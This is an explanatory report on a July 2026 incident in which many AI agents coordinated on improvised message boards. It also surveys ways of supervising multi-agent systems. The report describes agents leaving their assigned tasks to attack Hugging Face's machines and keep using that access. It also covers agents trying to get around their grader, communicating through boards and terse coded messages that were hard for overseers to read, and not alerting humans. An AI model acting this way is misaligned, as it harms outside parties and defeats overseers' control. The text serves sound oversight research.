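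The claim that these agents had nothing to lose came from the mistake about the grader. Agents that had seen an improperly obtained answer called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to disqualify them for it. In fact, they could have submitted that answer and passed. Besides wasting effort, the mistake led some agents to give up runs that could have succeeded.

Agents didn't always give in to pressure. The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, then decided that the likely benefit to the others didn't justify the danger to its own task. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

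### Joining the attack

Agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find information about how the grader worked. Few took part until the morning of 11 July, when one agent found a way in and another confirmed it and posted the news on the board. Hundreds then abandoned other work. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack.

The board had 533 active agents that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined in, some only briefly. Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and one agent could have several reasons. The reasons included information about the grader for 97 agents and solutions to their tasks for 89, but a direct assignment or an agreed division of labour for only 25 and helping others for 21. The researchers didn't have time to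 check these labels closely.

If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents joined because the attack served an aim they already had, not because a leader had told them to. The board may still have shaped that aim, since agents learned there about the supposed grader and heard that everyone was trying to deceive it.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because that would be a serious ethical risk, but kept using its access.

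At least one agent judged that another agent's activity was malicious and refused to take part, but this protected nobody because the rest carried on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that tried. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the board, where they were addressing the agents carrying out the attack.

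### Possible causes

The agents probably started searching because some of their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be attacked through the specified weakness, although they didn't intend this. An agent with an impossible task and days of budget left has a strong reason to look elsewhere. OpenAI had also started so many agents at once that those that looked were likely to find each other.

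Training may explain why the agents cooperated so readily. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. Such training could make an agent treat any request from a peer as part of its job. The investigation didn't cover training, so it did not test this explanation.

Agents may also have read their peers' requests as instructions. Requests and instructions both reach the model as text, so a message that begins with "assign" looks much like an order from someone with the authority to give one. One agent that agreed to risk its task reasoned that it should obey the collective. Few agents cited an assignment as a reason for joining the attack, which suggests that this was not the main cause there, but it may have mattered more for the risky experiments.

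The agents' similarity is another plausible factor. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, so a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade the next. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this similarity also helped agents understand messages that seem far too terse to make sense. If the agents had run on different models, more of them might have misunderstood the plan or objected to it.

The incident can't show how much each of these causes contributed. The 90% figure also covers only the agents on the board, a small minority of those OpenAI had started. These agents had already chosen to look for a way around their task and to work with others, so it doesn't follow that 90% of all the agents would have joined if invited.

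The board probably didn't arise by chance, because agents kept creating new ones. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system that agents had been using for these boards and erased their messages. The ExploitGym runs began the next day, and within about 24 hours the agents had started two more boards.

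## Supervising the dialogue while it happens

To supervise a conversation live, a person has to notice a problem while the agents are still working, understand it well enough to judge it, and stop it in time. This is difficult with one agent that works for hours, and harder with a group of equals, even when every agent is competent and means no harm.

### What a supervisor has to follow

When every assignment passes through a coordinator, a supervisor can monitor and intervene in one place. A program can hold an assignment there until a person approves it. But in peer-to-peer dialogue, any two agents can agree on a plan and act on it immediately. The 1,200 agents on the July 2026 message board could have formed about 719,000 pairs.

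A shared board makes agents' conversations easier to find. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the system hosting it, so a supervisor who knew about the board could have read most of that communication in one place. But the agents didn't need anyone's approval for the decisions they made there. Stopping a single agent would also have achieved little, because several agents passed on what they knew as their runs were ending.

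Information about the state of the joint work is also scattered, because each agent keeps its own history. In the street-light example, suppose C writes that it will check the spending records again, and B later writes that the cycle lanes are accounted for. A supervisor can't tell from these messages whether C has made the check or B has seen the result. To find out, the supervisor has to read both agents' histories, including tool results that neither agent mentioned.

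*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a log of messages leaves out what work remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence supports each claim of progress. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence. A log can record every call to a model or a tool but omit the message in which one agent handed a task to another, or the permissions that determined whether an action was allowed.

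A supervisor also needs some idea of what is normal, but agents that read each other's messages keep changing what is normal. In the first hours of the July board, most messages were about solving the tasks as intended. By 10 July most were about ways around the grader, and a day later most were about the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also invented mailboxes, file formats and signatures. An alarm that flagged any departure from the first evening's behaviour would soon have gone off for harmless inventions as well as harmful plans.

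Some harm is visible only when the agents' actions are added together. In an example from Ma and colleagues, service agents each granted a customer a credit within their own limit. Suppose four agents may each grant $40 and the company's cap is $100. Their credits can total $160, yet a program that checks each credit only against the agent's own limit approves all four. To catch the excess, the program must keep a running total across agents, and its designer has to foresee that this total matters.

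Finally, the agents' language can become hard for outsiders to read. The first message on the main July board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that posted it wanted ideas because nothing else in the program it was testing used the faulty code's output, which made its task impossible. The agents also gave ordinary words their own meanings. They called the grader "causal" because they believed it checked how an agent had obtained its answer. The board limited the length of messages, so agents had a reason to abbreviate even if they weren't hiding anything.

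*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department. The failures it warns about include communication that drifts until humans can no longer understand it. It also mentions oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### One message every six seconds

In July, a human reader would have reached that point quickly. The main board's first message appeared at 23:00 UTC on 8 July, and the investigation covered the period to the end of 13 July, 121 hours later. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in that time, an average of one every 6.2 seconds, day and night.

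If a person needs 30 seconds to read and judge a message, 70,000 messages take about 583 hours. Five people would have had to read around the clock for all five days. Traffic peaked on 11 July, when the supervisors would most have needed to keep up, so the average understates how many readers they would have needed that day.

Thirty seconds is too short to look up what a message refers to. That information is often in the sender's transcript, and Wijk and colleagues report that many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A transcript of two million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

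The messages were also mixed with other material in the copy of the board's storage area, which contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of these began with the two letters that agents used to mark their messages, and most of those were fragments of files. The investigators identified 5,855 complete or partial files and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer. The transcripts did not record times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events.

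OpenAI knew the board existed, so it could find most of the relevant transcripts among those of tens of thousands of agents by searching for the board's address. A live supervisor would not have known about the board and would first have had to recognise that agents were conversing at all.

Indirect signs can help with that. On 4 July, before the main board existed, agents overloaded the system they were using to communicate, and the outage led to a security investigation the next day. Monitoring a system's load takes much less work than reading messages, but it reveals little about what the agents are doing. The warning didn't solve the problem in this case, since agents started new boards soon after the experiments resumed.

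### How people supervise agents in practice

People don't always watch even one agent closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set limits before the work began, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the code afterwards. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning.

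Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had divided the work into small pieces. An agent finished each piece quickly, and its owner could test the result. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often noticed it from rough signs such as an unusually long running time. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

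The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the participants worked at the researchers' own company, so the habits they described may not be typical of developers today. The interviews also concerned people working with coding agents, not groups of peer agents, where the strategy that made live watching unnecessary would be hard to apply. A long discussion has no small finished pieces to test, and restarting one agent leaves its earlier messages in the others' histories.

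The participants generally had many years of programming experience, and their agents wrote code, which they could test by running it. Someone supervising a discussion of research hypotheses has no comparable test.

### When other models do the reading

An obvious remedy is to have AI agents monitor the conversation. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents in their investigation, but only after the event. Over six days they used about $400,000 worth of computation, which OpenAI supplied free, to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the board, or about $300 per transcript. Live monitoring might cost less if the agents looked for only a few warning signs, or more if they had to reread the context whenever a new message arrived.

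The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and didn't always emphasise the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they missed some errors for a while and expect that others remain.

The analysts repeatedly and uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. This may have made the agents' reasoning look more innocent than it was, or their coordination more impressive. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no case of an analyst lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

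The investigators believe that a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes. But people couldn't have covered the material in the time available. Better instructions improved the analysts' work somewhat, and so did returning to the evidence. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they went back twice and substantially revised their account each time.

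A live monitor has little time to revise its judgements, and even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of 70,000 messages over 121 hours, a person would have received 700 false alarms, or about one every ten minutes. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce the interruptions, but the monitor would miss more real problems.

### Is a written conversation easier to inspect?

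A conversation between agents can be hard to supervise even though every word of it is in writing. Agents must write out whatever they tell each other, whereas a single model does much of its work in internal calculations that nobody can read directly.

This is an advantage when different agents hold different information. In the street-light example, A could learn about the road-safety grant only from a message or a shared file. A supervisor who can see everything A received therefore knows whether A had that fact when it revised its test. If one agent had held the spending records from the start, the records might have influenced its answer without leaving a visible trace.

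However, each agent in a group of five still runs a model whose internal workings are unreadable, and the messages show what the agents told each other, which may differ from what led them to act. Developers in the interview study had seen agents describe one thing and do another, and one estimated that an agent's confident explanations were wrong about 10% of the time. A single agent usually also leaves a written record of its actions, and often of its reasoning, so the fair comparison is between one such record and several that refer to each other.

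Written dialogue is easier to inspect when the agents use ordinary language, the messages contain the facts and arguments on which the decision depends, and there are few enough messages to read. A three-round discussion among four agents about one hypothesis can meet all these conditions. The messages on the July board strayed far from ordinary language, and there were too many to read. The records were still valuable afterwards, because agents often wrote openly in their reasoning that an action was outside their task, and this helped investigators learn what the agents understood. However, such statements can prevent harm only if someone reads them before the agent acts.

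### Finding the agent and the step responsible

After learning that something has gone wrong, a supervisor has to find out where. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models can do this from the logs of failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. People had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

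Current models are stronger, so they may well do better. But the task is hard for people too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, human annotators' first labels agreed less about which step caused a failure than about which agent did. A failure may have no single origin. If agent A makes a false claim, B repeats it and C fails to check it, correcting any one of these errors could have prevented the wrong result.

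An agent's own account of who started a conversation may also be wrong. The agent that started the main July board apparently thought that the others had independently discovered how to send messages, and didn't realise how much it had inspired them. If asked, it might have sincerely given the wrong answer. The investigators had to trace messages back to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them.

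Blaming the wrong agent for an error can do harm during a live run. If a supervisor stops C for failing to check the claim, A and B still have the false claim in their histories and may pass it to C's replacement. When the source of the error is uncertain, pausing the whole group may be safer, but it also interrupts agents whose work is sound.

### Looking for changes in the whole group

A supervisor can watch for unusual changes in the group instead of following individual messages. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the control chart, which factories use to notice when a production process has gone wrong. The chart tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement leaves its usual range.

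To obtain a measurement for a group of agents, a program puts the same set of questions to every agent at each step and converts the answers to embeddings. It then places the agents on a scale so that those with similar answers are close together. By comparing the whole group's positions at different steps, it reduces the state of the group at each step to one number. The chart takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that number over a reference period, and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside the range:

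μ − *k*σ to μ + *k*σ

A larger *k* gives fewer false alarms but makes the chart less sensitive. Suppose the number averages 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If *k* is 3, the permitted range is 8.5 to 11.5. If the agents gradually learn from each other and the number rises by 0.005 per step, its average reaches 11.5 after 300 steps, and a chart with a fixed range starts to give constant false alarms.

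An adaptive chart recalculates the range from recent values. If it uses the last 200 steps, their mean stays only about 0.5 behind the current value, so ordinary learning rarely sets off the alarm, but a sudden jump of 2 points would still set it off.

Helm and colleagues observed both effects in a simulation with five GPT-4o-mini agents. The agents asked each other 50 questions, and the right answers to ten of them changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. The fixed chart repeatedly raised alarms over this learning, while the adaptive chart raised few.

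The researchers then had one agent begin to give planted answers. In 100 simulated runs of each kind, the adaptive chart's alarms rose sharply when the change was fast, at all three sensitivity levels tested. The chart detected gradual change much less often, and at the least sensitive level its results were nearly the same as in runs with no faulty agent. These tests used a simple program instead of the language model to save money, so they are weaker evidence about real agents.

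Even a sudden change stops causing extra alarms once it fills the reference period, because it has then become the chart's baseline. With a 200-step period, an operator has at most 200 steps to respond before the warning fades, although the faulty behaviour may continue. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that every monitor involves some version of this conflict between tolerating legitimate learning and detecting harmful drift.

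As built, the method isn't ready for live use. It calculates the scale from the complete run, including later steps, and doesn't identify which agent caused a change. It also requires the agents to answer extra questions, and asking 1,200 agents fifty questions each would produce 60,000 answers at every check. Such a chart might have shown the abrupt turn on 11 July, when hundreds of agents dropped other work, but a person would still have had to find out whether their new work was useful or harmful.

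### Keeping a record of the work as well as the talk

Zhang and colleagues propose recording information that a message log leaves out. Their system keeps one record of what the agents did and another of the remaining work, with an agent responsible for each piece. A third record links the two by storing the evidence for every change. When an agent claims to have finished something, the auditing program checks the evidence before marking the work as done.

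In the street-light discussion, the record would contain an open item, "find out what the grant paid for", assigned to C. If A claimed that the grant covered only lights and B repeated this, the program would look for a spending record that supported the claim. If it found none, it would leave the item open however many agents agreed, so that the group would not mistake repetition for confirmation.

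In tests with teams of three agents, the researchers compared a program that only observed these records with one that also sent unsupported or badly assigned work back for repair. The score for correct final results rose from 63.8% with observation alone to 78.9% with repair in controlled simulations, and from 35.6% to 66.7% in runs with a language model. Observation alone scored below the best of four simpler arrangements, which reached 67.1% and 49.5%, so the benefit seems to come from acting on the records during the run.

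The language-model runs used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and covered only 18 matched cases in which the model chose among prepared options. Stronger agents may make fewer of the mistakes that the program corrected. The method also assumes that the agents cooperate and that someone has specified in advance what counts as valid evidence. Specifying this is feasible for a calculation or a budget. For an open-ended hypothesis, the program could flag a claim without a source but couldn't judge whether the idea was good.

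### Designing a group that people can supervise

Changing the conversation may be more effective than building a better monitor for an unrestricted one. One option is to give the agents fewer links. Ten agents in a ring, each connected to two neighbours, have 10 links instead of 45 and make 20 readings per round instead of 90. But a fact known to one agent may then need five rounds to reach the agent opposite, and any agent on the way can distort it or leave it out. The restriction also has to hold in practice, which it did not in July, when the agents were supposed to have no links.

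Limits on rounds and messages keep the dialogue short enough for a person to read. If ten agents may each write two messages an hour, a supervisor has at most 20 an hour to read, compared with an average of nearly 580 on the July board. However, agents may have to stop before a useful reply arrives. It is better to restrict the number of messages than to make each one very short, because a length limit would encourage the abbreviations that made the July messages hard to read.

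A designer can also require structured messages, with separate fields for the claim, its source, any request and the agent expected to respond. A program can then reject claims that lack a source and list unanswered requests. However, a message can have every field filled in and still be unclear. The July agents labelled their messages so consistently that the investigators could sort most of them automatically, but the contents were still hard to understand. Wang and colleagues similarly point out that records with the same structure don't necessarily have the same meaning. Strict forms may also discourage half-formed ideas, which are often what a brainstorming group needs.

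The program that runs an agent can require a person's approval for consequential actions, such as spending money, contacting outsiders or deleting data. Reid and colleagues describe such checkpoints as a function of the software around the model. The checkpoints let agents talk freely while a person controls what they do outside the conversation. The approval has to come from outside the group of agents. When one agent on the July board considered e-mailing the owner of a private data set to ask for access, it sought consent only from the other agents.

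Approving requests takes a person's time and keeps agents waiting. If ten agents each make three requests an hour and a person needs four minutes to assess each one, an hour's requests take two hours to assess. The person will then fall behind or start approving requests without reading them. Approval is therefore practical only for a small number of actions, and minor actions that individually need no approval can still add up to serious harm.

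A group can also talk as equals while it looks for ideas and leave decisions to a coordinator. Since agents in brainstorming sessions tended to stay close to a leader's opening, the coordinator should join only after the others have made their proposals. It would collect the proposals and objections, choose what to pursue, and be the only agent able to start consequential actions, so a supervisor could concentrate on those decisions. Using a coordinator would bring back the usual weaknesses, including delays and dependence on one agent's judgement. The coordinator's summary may also omit a correct minority objection, so the supervisor needs access to the original messages.

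The choice of measures depends on who runs the agents. An organisation that owns all the agents can impose any of these measures and stop every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this case from agents of several organisations working under shared rules, and from agents meeting on the open internet with no central authority. In the last two cases, no single organisation can control all the agents, so each has to decide which outside agents its own may deal with.

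*PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes a way to make that decision without a central registry. An existing member of the network checks a newcomer's identity by some means outside the network, then signs a certificate stating who the newcomer is and what it can do. Each agent chooses how long a chain of certificates it will accept. If A has certified B and B has certified C, an agent that starts from A trusts only B if it accepts one link, and both B and C if it accepts two.

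Laws and Nita-Rotaru report that the system kept precision above 99% while agents joined and left. A short chain keeps out more strangers but also more agents with useful knowledge, and checking identities outside the network takes effort. The certificates also cover only the agents, not their messages, so an agent with a valid certificate can still repeat a false claim in good faith, as the July agents did when they told newcomers about a check that didn't exist.
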